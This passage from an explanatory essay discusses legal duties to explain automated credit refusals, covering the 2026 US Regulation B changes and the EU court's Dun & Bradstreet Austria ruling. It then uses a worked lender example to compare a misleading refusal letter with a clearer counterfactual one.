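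The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the CFPB's official page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects alone. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for particular groups. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists the same three principal changes and says they took effect on July 21. None of them concerns refusal notices, so the duty to state the principal reasons appears to be unchanged. But an applicant who discovers that a neutral-looking feature disadvantages a protected group can no longer use the effects test to challenge it.

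The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which an Austrian court found insufficient.

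The Court ruled on February 27, 2025 that the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the organisation objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

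The press release, which is not itself binding, presents a counterfactual explanation as one suitable option rather than a duty. It refers to a change in the data, not in the person's life, so changing an input fits its wording. It does not specify which data to vary.

### Wording an explanation

Suppose a lender's classifier takes an applicant's income, subtracts their debt and adds £5,000 if they have a savings account. It approves everyone with a total of at least £30,000. As before, the account merely signals a steady job. An applicant earns £32,000, owes £6,000 and has no savings account. Her total is £26,000, and the lender sends her this letter:

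> We refused your application because you do not have a savings account. Opening one would make you a more reliable borrower.

The first sentence leaves out her income and debt, although changing either could also have got her the loan. The second sentence is false. The letter also omits what has to stay the same. If she borrowed £2,000 to put into a new account, her debt would rise to £8,000 and her total would be £29,000, so the lender would refuse her again.

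The lender cannot always solve the problem by leaving out the account, because US law requires the lender to name it if it was a principal reason for the refusal. A better letter names the account and immediately explains what it does not mean, since participants in Tešić and Hahn's experiment also saw their reminder right before giving advice. Advice on becoming a more reliable borrower would have to name causes of repayment instead.

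> Our computer model refused your application. It used three pieces of information, which were your income (£32,000), your debt (£6,000) and whether you have a savings account (you do not). With the other two entries unchanged, the model would have approved your application if you had an income of at least £36,000, a debt of no more than £2,000, or a savings account. The model counts savings accounts because past customers who had one repaid more often, but this does not mean that opening an account makes anyone more likely to repay. In real life, changing one of these things may affect the others. For example, borrowing money to open an account would increase your debt. We may also update the model before you apply again. If any of the information above is wrong, please tell us, and we will reconsider the decision.
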